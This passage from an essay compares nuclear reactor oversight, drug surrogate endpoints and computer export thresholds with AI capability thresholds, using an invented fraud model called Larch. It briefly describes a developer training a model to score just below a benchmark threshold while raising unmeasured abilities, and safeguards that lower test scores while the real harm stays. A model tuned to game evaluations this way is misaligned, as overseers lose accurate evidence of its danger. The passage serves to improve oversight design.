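Two other rules in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* make the matrix harder to get around. If an indicator returns to green before the extra inspection is complete, the NRC issues a finding with the indicator's previous colour, so the reactor can't leave its column just by waiting. NRC staff who want to depart from the prescribed responses need approval from the agency's top official, who must tell the Commission. Most AI companies have no comparable rule for exceptions to their frameworks.

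### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had seeped through cracked nozzles in the lid and evaporated, and the acid left behind corroded the steel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure water at that spot.

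The plant's indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion. The closest one measured coolant leaks, and a slow seep can stay well within its limits, which come from the plant's licence. Before introducing the new process, the NRC had tested its indicators on 17 reactors it had already rated by other means, including Davis-Besse, which it used as an example of an average plant.

According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had already considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and thought serious damage unlikely, because somebody would notice the leaks first. The NRC agreed. Like Boeing's classification of MCAS, this judgement relied on people noticing a problem in time.

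An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the three causes the task force found. The NRC, the owner and the industry had not followed up on experience at other plants. The owner had not made sure that safety problems got proper attention, and the NRC had not used information it already had when it assessed the plant. The indicators had not shown the corrosion, and inspectors with access to the plant had also missed it. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two.

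The NRC later rated the corrosion as a red finding. The plant had therefore gone from green to red with no warning in between, which the NRC had hoped its indicators would prevent. The agency moved Davis-Besse out of the normal matrix into a special process for reactors shut down with serious problems. It was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had corrected the organisational failures behind the incident.

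The NRC expects a few serious events to occur "with little or no advanced indication of declining performance", and relies on inspections for what the indicators don't cover.

### Indicators that are nearly always green

In 2025, only five of 95 US reactors were in the second column, as Davies (2026) reports in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025*. Almost every reactor gets the same grade, so the indicators may fail to distinguish between them, like a saturated AI test. But the NRC mainly needs to know when a plant is getting worse, so an indicator that has been green for 20 years is still useful if it turns white before an accident.

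The evidence that the indicators do this is mixed, and much of it is old. In the trial on 17 reactors, they could generally separate poor plants from superior ones but were less effective for plants in the middle. A separate check of the indicator for radioactive releases used 11 poor performers and six good ones. Only poor performers were rated white, four in all, so a white result was informative. But seven of the 13 green plants were also poor performers.

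Unplanned changes in power and failures of safety systems were the two indicators that best matched the NRC's earlier judgements. The NRC regards them as leading indicators, but it couldn't tie either one to a particular level of risk, so neither has a yellow or red band. A developer choosing measures for an AI model may also have to choose between one that gives early warning and one that corresponds to a known level of risk.

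One indicator tracks complicated scrams, where operators have to do more than usual to keep the reactor safe. A later check covering 2003 to mid-2006 found that it picked up every event involving a scram that the NRC had separately identified as significant, wherever there was enough information to tell. The indicator can therefore be used to identify serious events after they happen, but predicting them is harder. Davis-Besse had no such event before its corrosion was discovered.

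The green–white lines are based largely on data from the 1990s. If plants have improved since then, or their owners have become better at managing the numbers, a line that once singled out the worst 5% may now single out almost no plants. The NRC could redraw the lines around current performance, as it did in March 2000, when it lowered the limit for unplanned power changes from eight to six. That would make the indicators more sensitive, but also bring extra inspections to plants that are as safe as those the NRC used to consider normal.

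### Fewer inspections in 2026

The NRC instead concluded that the fleet's performance had improved, and it reduced its inspections. On 25 March 2026, it voted for a leaner process. Together with changes from 2025 and proposed security changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency also cites better technology, an act of Congress and an executive order from President Trump as reasons for the changes. It is keeping the seven cornerstones, and it assumes that at least two resident inspectors will remain at every operating reactor, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes.

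In May, the NRC changed how inspectors screen for performance deficiencies. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) also lists new criteria for entering columns 2, 3 and 4, and changes to the treatment of white findings that owners identify themselves. Owners have more reason to look for faults if they face lighter consequences for the ones they report. But the NRC would then depend more on owners' honesty about what they find.

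Critics of the cuts object to that dependence. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where self-inspections overlooked safety problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). An NRC employee also told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed.

The NRC's argument that better performance justifies fewer inspection hours is reasonable, since inspecting a safer fleet as much as before wastes inspectors' time. However, inspections supply much of the evidence that the fleet is safer. If inspectors find problems at the same rate per hour, 38% fewer hours will produce 38% fewer findings, and reactors will look better without being any safer. The NRC could check for this by keeping a random group of reactors on the old schedule and comparing how many problems inspectors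 find there.

### Oversight after release

An AI company that tests a model once and then decides whether to release it has few options and a strong reason to dispute a bad result. A white result has much milder consequences for a reactor's owner, so the NRC can respond to weak evidence without first proving that the plant is dangerous.

The developer of Larch, the invented fraud model, could use the same approach. It accepts $50 million a year in added losses. With the banks' help, it could estimate actual losses every quarter and set its bands below that limit:

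- **White:** Losses reach a rate of $10 million a year, and outside reviewers check the monitoring.
- **Yellow:** They reach $25 million, and only verified customers keep access.
- **Red:** They reach $40 million, and the developer withdraws the model.

These bands would have caught the effect of Larch's price cut, which retesting the model would have missed.

Counting losses works for fraud because there are many small cases. A developer can't wait for the first biological attack, just as the NRC can't wait for meltdowns, so the developer would have to track earlier failures. Examples are the share of dangerous test requests that get past its filters and how long a broken filter goes unnoticed, since the length of time matters as much as the fault, as with Heron Point's pump.

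Inspectors could find problems that no test of a model would reveal. For example, Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off for conversations with contractors for 11 months. The model's test scores would have been the same throughout, but an inspector comparing lists of all the company's traffic and its filtered traffic could have noticed the gap in the first quarter.

The last step of the matrix works only if somebody can shut the system down. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication, so for models with published weights, most of the graded responses would have to come before release.

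## Drug approval based on substitute measures

Drug regulators approve some drugs on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result, scan or physical sign that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, they may use blood pressure in place of strokes, or tumour shrinkage in place of survival. They do this because waiting to see whether patients live longer often takes years and thousands of participants. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, track small failures because they can't wait for meltdowns. A surrogate is a proxy, like the play money in the test of Larch, the invented fraud model.

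Substitute measures can make trials much smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial testing whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Counting deaths or symptomatic cancers could have required more than 50,000 men, and counting cancers found by biopsy cut that number by about two-thirds. But roughly 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. The drug could therefore prevent many of the cancers that a biopsy detects without preventing any deaths.

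A valid surrogate must be correlated with the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Grey hair, for example, is correlated with a higher risk of dying soon, but colouring it doesn't reduce that risk. The correlation is usually easy to check, but the second requirement is not.

Blood pressure is the standard example of a substitute measure that works. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) notes that lowering it clearly reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug for high blood pressure only has to lower it to be approved. Fleming and DeMets were more cautious, because a new type of drug may also cause harm that blood pressure doesn't reflect. Cholesterol shows the need for caution, since it was a misleading measure for some treatments but not for others. Across 50 trials of diets and older drugs, treatment lowered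 cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but it raised deaths from other causes by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later large trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the manufacturers marketed them vigorously and that doctors also used them for harmless extra beats. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, although nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives.

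The US government sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this. It began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms.

Everyone first took the drugs openly so that doctors could find one that worked on the extra beats, which they did for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. A smaller part of the trial, with 272 patients, tested a third drug, moricizine. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for the other two drugs after an average of ten months.

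| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm, or cardiac arrests survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final count was 63 deaths among patients given the drugs and 26 among those who weren't, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. If only a tenth of the 200,000 users resembled the trial's patients, the drugs would have caused nearly 1,000 extra deaths in ten months.

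The design makes this result especially strong evidence against the proxy. The open phase ensured that a drug had already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison, yet more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

The trial's safety board stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989. Moricizine had shown no significant difference from placebo by then, but Maloney warned that one might appear with more patients. A difference did appear in the follow-up trial, where 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) records that the researchers stopped this trial early too.

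### Why suppressing the beats did not save lives

Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. That would explain why the drugs didn't help patients, but not why they killed some. The drugs must also have done harm in some way that a count of extra beats doesn't measure. Doctors already knew that the drugs could make some patients' heart rhythms worse.

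The exact mechanism was still unknown when the final results appeared. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* points to a later finding that the drugs raised the risk of death 8.7-fold among patients with one type of heart attack, called non-Q-wave, compared with 1.7-fold among the others. This suggests that the drugs were dangerous mainly in heart muscle that was short of blood, and less so in muscle that had already scarred.

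Non-fatal rhythm disturbances, fainting and new heart attacks were about as common with the drugs as with placebo. A doctor watching for early signs of trouble would therefore have seen nothing unusual, and only a comparison of deaths could reveal the effect.

The result also applies to a narrower group than many doctors have assumed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended it from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Flecainide is still used and has a good safety record in carefully selected patients whose hearts are otherwise healthy. A surrogate's value therefore depends on which patients take the drug as well as on the drug itself.

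### How often early approvals are confirmed

Despite such failures, the FDA has had a formal route for approving drugs based on surrogates since 1992, called accelerated approval. It is for serious conditions without good treatments. The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company doesn't carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

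*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examines what happened to cancer drugs approved this way. It covers 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately, and all had more than five years of follow-up. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* has a larger and slightly more recent count.

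| | 46 uses approved 2013–2017, median follow-up 6.3 years | 166 uses approved 1992–2022, position in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% |
| Still undecided | 15% | 20% |

Of the 46 uses in the first group, only 20 (43%) improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine converted to regular approval without such evidence. Seven trials were unfinished, and the share would rise to 59% if all of them succeeded. A failed trial also doesn't prove that a drug is useless, because a larger or longer one might have found an effect.

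Much of the gap arises because the FDA often accepts one surrogate as confirmation of another. Liu and colleagues also examined 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on overall survival and 28 on surrogates, mostly the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. It granted the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

That measure can be a weak guide to survival. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) cites an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The correlation between a drug's effect on this measure and its effect on survival was 0.42, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in survival effects between trials. The interval was very wide, from 0.04 to 0.81, so the link could be almost absent or strong.

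*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, got a cancer drug early through approval based on substitute measures up to 2020. About 80% took it for a use that later won regular approval, and about 17% for one that the FDA or the company later withdrew. In 2020 alone, the share for withdrawn uses was 26%.

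Some newer evidence also favours early access. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs it studied in solid tumours. Most of the team works for Genentech, a drug company. The data come from ordinary care, where doctors may give a new drug to patients who were likely to do better anyway, so I would put more weight on the randomised trials.

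### Starting the trial before approval

Companies can easily postpone a promised trial once a drug is on sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some confirmatory trials still had no final protocol or had enrolled no patients more than a year after approval. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power in December 2022 to require that a trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards.

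If a three-year trial starts a year before approval, patients take an unproven drug for two years, compared with four if the trial starts a year after approval. Recruitment may also be harder after approval, because patients can get the drug without risking a placebo.

Under the law, the FDA "may" use this power, but the agency has treated it as close to a rule. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way even if the drug looked safe and effective. In March 2024, the FDA rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because enrolment in its confirmatory trials was not far enough along. A Regeneron executive complained that companies didn't know what "well underway" meant, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*.

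Under the FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial must have started enrolling and have a target completion date, among other conditions, to count as underway. If it is behind schedule, the FDA may look at how many participants have joined, how fast they are joining and how many sites are open. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that companies should propose their own benchmarks for these factors. This approach is sensible because it turns a vague promise into something an official can check.

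Premier Research, which sells services to drug companies, describes one drug that fell short of the FDA's standard for confirmatory trials and one that met it. The FDA refused the first because its trial was still in the dose-finding stage and hadn't begun enrolling for the confirmatory part. The confirmatory trial for the second, tofersen, which treats a rare inherited form of motor neurone disease, began in June 2021, before the company applied for approval.

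It is still unclear whether the reform makes confirmation faster or more frequent, because the drugs in both counts above were approved before it could have had much effect. But a confirmatory trial that is already under way can catch problems. IntuitionLabs, another vendor, reports that the cancer drug Tazverik left the market in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial found a safety problem.

### Benchmark scores as surrogates

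A benchmark score stands in for real harm as a surrogate measure stands in for survival in a drug trial. Developers often justify a benchmark by pointing out that better models score higher and are also more useful to criminals, but this is only a correlation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that surrogates in medicine commonly predict which patients will live longer but fail to predict how a treatment will affect survival.

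In this comparison, a safeguard corresponds to a treatment. Suppose a developer trains a model to fail a set of questions about dangerous biology, and its score falls from 80% to 30%. The harm may not have fallen at all if an attacker can recover the knowledge with different prompts or a little further training. As in CAST, the developer would have improved the substitute measure and assumed that the outcome had improved too.

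A surrogate may also stop predicting the outcome when the technology changes. DeMets and colleagues warn that evidence for a surrogate in one class of drugs may not hold in another. A score that predicted harm from chatbots may predict harm poorly for agents that can order supplies and run for days, so a developer should check it again for each new type of system.

A threshold based on a proxy therefore needs two things in writing: the evidence that the proxy predicts the harm, and a date by which somebody will check. Larch's developer could arrange before release for banks to report frauds in which criminals used the model. Suppose that after six months the banks' data imply a real success rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.15% in the play-money test. The test understates the danger by a factor of 3.3, so the developer should lower the threshold on the test to match:

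corrected test threshold = 0.25% × (0.15% ÷ 0.5%) = 0.075%

Larch would then be at twice its threshold. If the data hadn't arrived by the date, the developer could restrict access to verified customers until the data came in. The 2022 reform suggests that the banks should send reports before release, because a company with a product on sale has less reason to hurry.

There is less time to check a substitute measure in AI than in medicine. Cancer drugs that won regular approval took a median of 3.1 years to get it, whereas METR's task suite lasted about 13 months. A study of one model may finish after the developer has replaced that model, so studies should include several models of different strengths. They could then test whether higher scores go with more harm, a relationship that might also hold for the next model.

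### Harm that nobody can test directly

Nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe the way researchers run trials of a drug's benefits. CAST produced its first result only after 78 deaths, but its patients had consented, had a serious heart condition, and had good reason to hope that the drug would help. No ethics board would let researchers give a weapons-capable model to half of a group of extremists and count the victims.

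Researchers can test some of the steps that lead to harm, as the laboratory trial of AI help for novices did. But completing the trial's harmless tasks is still a surrogate for carrying out an attack, and no later trial will confirm that one predicts the other. For mass-casualty weapons, experts will therefore have to judge that connection, so the developer needs a wider safety margin and has to act before it has proof.

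The consequences of a wrong guess also fall on different people. A patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a drug with a 43% record of confirmed benefit, because waiting could be worse. People harmed by a criminal using an AI model never had that choice. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence than the FDA's "reasonably likely" standard before using a proxy to clear a model for release.

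## Computer export limits overtaken by technology

The US government requires a licence to export very fast computers to certain countries, because the machines that forecast weather can also help design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. The rule uses speed as a proxy for military usefulness, much as drug approval uses laboratory results as a proxy for survival. But a fixed speed threshold becomes outdated as computers improve, unlike a blood pressure of 140, which means much the same today as it did in 1990. Ordinary desktops have long since overtaken the supercomputers of that year.

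In the 1990s the Commerce Department, which issues the licences, measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy anything, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Buyers in those countries needed a licence only for computers above a set speed.

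| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

### A thousandfold rise in ten years

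The last limit is 974 times the first, almost ten doublings in ten years, but the rise was very uneven. Between January 1996 and July 1999 the limits did not change, and single processors overtook the military limit. *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, lists the processors on sale in October 1999. The Motorola G4 scored 2,469 MTOPS, the AMD Athlon 2,130 and Intel's Pentium III 1,710.

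The standstill made a lot of work for officials. From November 1997, exporters had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. By August 1999 the government had approved 4,092 computers, only 141 of which had needed a licence.

Other limits stayed the same because regulators forgot to update them. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked a 500-MTOPS level elsewhere in its rules when it raised the main limit. Another control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s.

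Once the government started raising the main limit, the limit rose much faster than ordinary computers improved. The civilian limit went from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS in two and a half years, doubling every seven and a half months. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which means desktop performance had doubled every 20 to 31 months since the Pentium III of late 1999.

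The difference arose because officials based the limit on a different kind of machine. The 1999 limit roughly matched a server with eight Pentium chips. The 2002 limit matched one with 32 Itaniums, a newer Intel chip that scored 6,500 by itself. Nearly all of the fifteenfold rise came from faster chips, a factor of 3.7, and more of them, a factor of four. The government was therefore keeping up with technology while also allowing exports of much bigger machines.

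### The wait that Congress imposed

Congress had tried to slow such increases. The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998 required the President to send Congress a report before raising the computer speed above which exporters had to notify the government. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers of that speed, every significant military use for them, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report, until Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

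Both increases took effect after a waiting period, and the 28,000 MTOPS level lasted only 22 days before the 85,000 level replaced it. President Clinton reported the increase to 28,000 in August 2000, and the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set 26 February 2001 as the date when exporters could stop notifying the government about slower machines. He reported the increase to 85,000 in January 2001, and *High Performance Computer Export*, a Commerce Department page, lists 20 March as its starting date.

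The 180-day wait itself did little to make the limits obsolete. If computers double in speed every two years, they get about 19% faster in 180 days, but more than three times as fast in three and a half years, which is how long the government went without proposing an increase.

### Limits set by what was on sale

The reports were supposed to make the government explain what it was giving up, but GAO found them inadequate each time. The 1999 report to Congress concluded that computers of every speed had significant military uses. It justified the new limits by calling slower machines so widely available that they were "uncontrollable", but never defined the term. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) points out that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses at speeds up to the new limit. The government had chosen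 that limit, 28,000 MTOPS, because it expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be common within months.

Commerce had a reasonable principle behind this. In 1998, according to GAO, it held that a limit works only if it is above what buyers can get from other countries. A lower one costs American companies sales without denying anyone a computer. But the government did not check the facts carefully. In 2002 it raised the limit to 190,000 because, it said, ten companies would soon sell servers that fast. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. The claim had come from the computer industry, and Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply.

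Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own needs. A 2001 report from the US nuclear weapons agency concluded that as little as 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapon designers. The other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

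Commerce replied that it had done a thorough review. The State Department conceded gaps in the justification but argued that fast computers could no longer be controlled, because buyers could link slower ones together. That argument is better than the one in the report to Congress. It also implies that the limit should have been scrapped altogether, since 190,000 MTOPS was no easier to defend than 85,000.

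### What MTOPS stopped measuring

By 2000, people had used parts that anyone could buy to link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. GAO included a photograph of a cluster in India. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because the owner had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software does on a single large machine. A Defense Department analysis found that a cluster was not equivalent to a single machine. Even so, a limit on individual machines could no longer stop a determined buyer from assembling more computing power than the limit allowed.

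MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Government and industry experts found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two. A Stanford study for the government called MTOPS a poor basis for export control as early as 1995, but the measure remained in use for another decade, partly because Congress had written it into law.

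In 2006 the government replaced it with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. (A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.) The new measure counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers and gives more weight to vector processors, the specialised chips in some supercomputers:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × teraflops from vector processors + 0.3 × teraflops from other processors

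The new limit was a score of 0.75. A vector machine capable of 2 teraflops scores 1.8 and needs a licence, while a cluster of ordinary processors with the same raw speed scores 0.6 and doesn't. The different treatment made sense because vector machines did better on some important scientific work and were much harder to buy. The government based the limit partly on its own tests and on the clusters China already had. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the government's report to Congress still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 act.

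The new measure suited the supercomputers of its time, but not AI. Officials left out calculations on short numbers because counting them exaggerated a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. AI training relies mainly on such calculations, so a chip could be excellent for AI and still get a low score.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The Commerce Department therefore used a different measure when it restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scored 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

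Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a connection speed of 400. The restriction did not cover the A800 because it applied only to chips that met both conditions. Nvidia also sold a slower-connecting version of its next chip, the H100, as the H800.

In October 2023 the department stopped using connection speed as a criterion. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, now called total processing performance, needed a licence. So did any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, of at least 5.92. Without the density rule, a buyer could have replaced one banned chip with two small ones. A hypothetical chip that scores 2,400 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 8, so it needs a licence. Its maker could avoid this only by spreading the same performance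 over more than 405 square millimetres, which would make each chip more expensive.

The department also set a lower band, which began at a score of 2,400 for most large chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It calculated far more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The new measure did not account for memory, and neither had MTOPS. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence.

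Nvidia broke no rule with these chips. The limit was public, so Nvidia knew exactly how much performance it could sell, and it had a strong incentive to sell that much. An AI developer could do the same with a threshold based on one benchmark, by training a model to score just below the threshold while improving the abilities the benchmark doesn't measure.

### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy in January. The government now considers applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the government still presumes denial for faster chips. That presumption previously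 began at a total processing performance of 4,800, so the threshold rose more than fourfold in 27 months. It doubled every 13 months, which is close to the average pace of the MTOPS limits.

The government seems to have set the new limit to suit existing products. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. *BIS Reverses Course*, an analysis by the data-centre company Introl, gives their scores as 15,832 and 20,800, which puts the AMD chip 1% below the limit.

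However, the rule makes it much harder to design a new chip to fall just under the limit. A chip must have been on sale in the US when the rule appeared, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. A chip made only for China, like the A800, would fail both conditions. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. AI developers could borrow the idea of independent testing, since a threshold is harder to game if an outsider tests the same model that the public will use.

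But the cap is a share of American sales, so it sets no fixed limit on China's total computing power. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000 and link them together. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how some Chinese companies could instead rent time in other countries on processors they could not legally import. Others smuggled chips. In one case, US prosecutors say smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*.

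On 16 November the government responded with new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and told data centres with American AI chips to check their customers more closely. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that the company gave no reason. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China.

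### Should a limit rise automatically?

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, defending the January rule by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Raising the limit on a schedule is one way to do this, and it would have helped in the late 1990s, when the limit did not change. But it would not have fixed MTOPS, which measured the wrong thing wherever the limit was set, or stopped Nvidia from designing a chip to fit each new limit.

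If a limit's only problem is that it has stood still, raising it on a fixed schedule has real advantages. Had the civilian limit doubled every two years from 7,000 in January 1996, exporters could have planned for the increases, and industry could not have won a huge one by predicting servers that hardly anyone was making. The limit would have reached about 24,000 by July 1999, nearly twice what the government chose that month, and 56,000 by January 2002, less than a third of the actual figure. But somebody still has to choose the rate, and doubling every 18 months would have produced 112,000 by January 2002.

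The objection is that military uses of computers remain dangerous as computers improve. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which was little more than half as fast as the Pentium III of 1999. A limit that always stayed above ordinary computers would therefore, by 1999, have allowed the export of computers powerful enough to design the most advanced American fighter, or to do anything else that needed no more computing power.

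A moving limit is reasonable if its main purpose is to keep the US ahead of China, because what matters then is the gap between them. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If the government kept allowing chips that far behind, it would allow Blackwell as soon as Rubin had a successor. That might preserve the US lead, but Blackwell would still be as useful for weapons as it is today.

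An export limit meant to prevent a particular weapon should stay at the computer speed that the weapon requires. Once ordinary computers pass that speed, the limit no longer works, and raising it only hides this. The government then has to find another safeguard. For nuclear weapons, it could protect the data from past tests, which a country needs to simulate an explosion and which few countries have. It could also check how buyers use their computers, but this was not working well in China, where more than 700 checks were outstanding in early 2002.

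AI capability thresholds are mostly of this second kind. A model that helps someone make a pandemic virus does not become safer when rival models can do it too. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented fraud model, replaced its 0.25% threshold with a rule that Larch may be up to twice as successful as the best freely available model. If a rival published a model that succeeded 0.5% of the time, Larch could reach a success rate of 1% and cause $200 million in losses a year. Criminals could cause half of that with the rival's model anyway, but the other $100 million is twice what the developer accepts. Some limits, such as those on training compute, should even become stricter as algorithms improve.

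A review that starts automatically would avoid most of these problems. Officials could set the limit according to the harm it is meant to prevent and agree to review it whenever an ordinary product reaches half of it. They would then have a few months to justify the limit, change the unit or adopt another safeguard. For the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS, the review would probably have started in early 1998, when a typical new processor reached 1,000 MTOPS. The President didn't propose any change until more than a year later.
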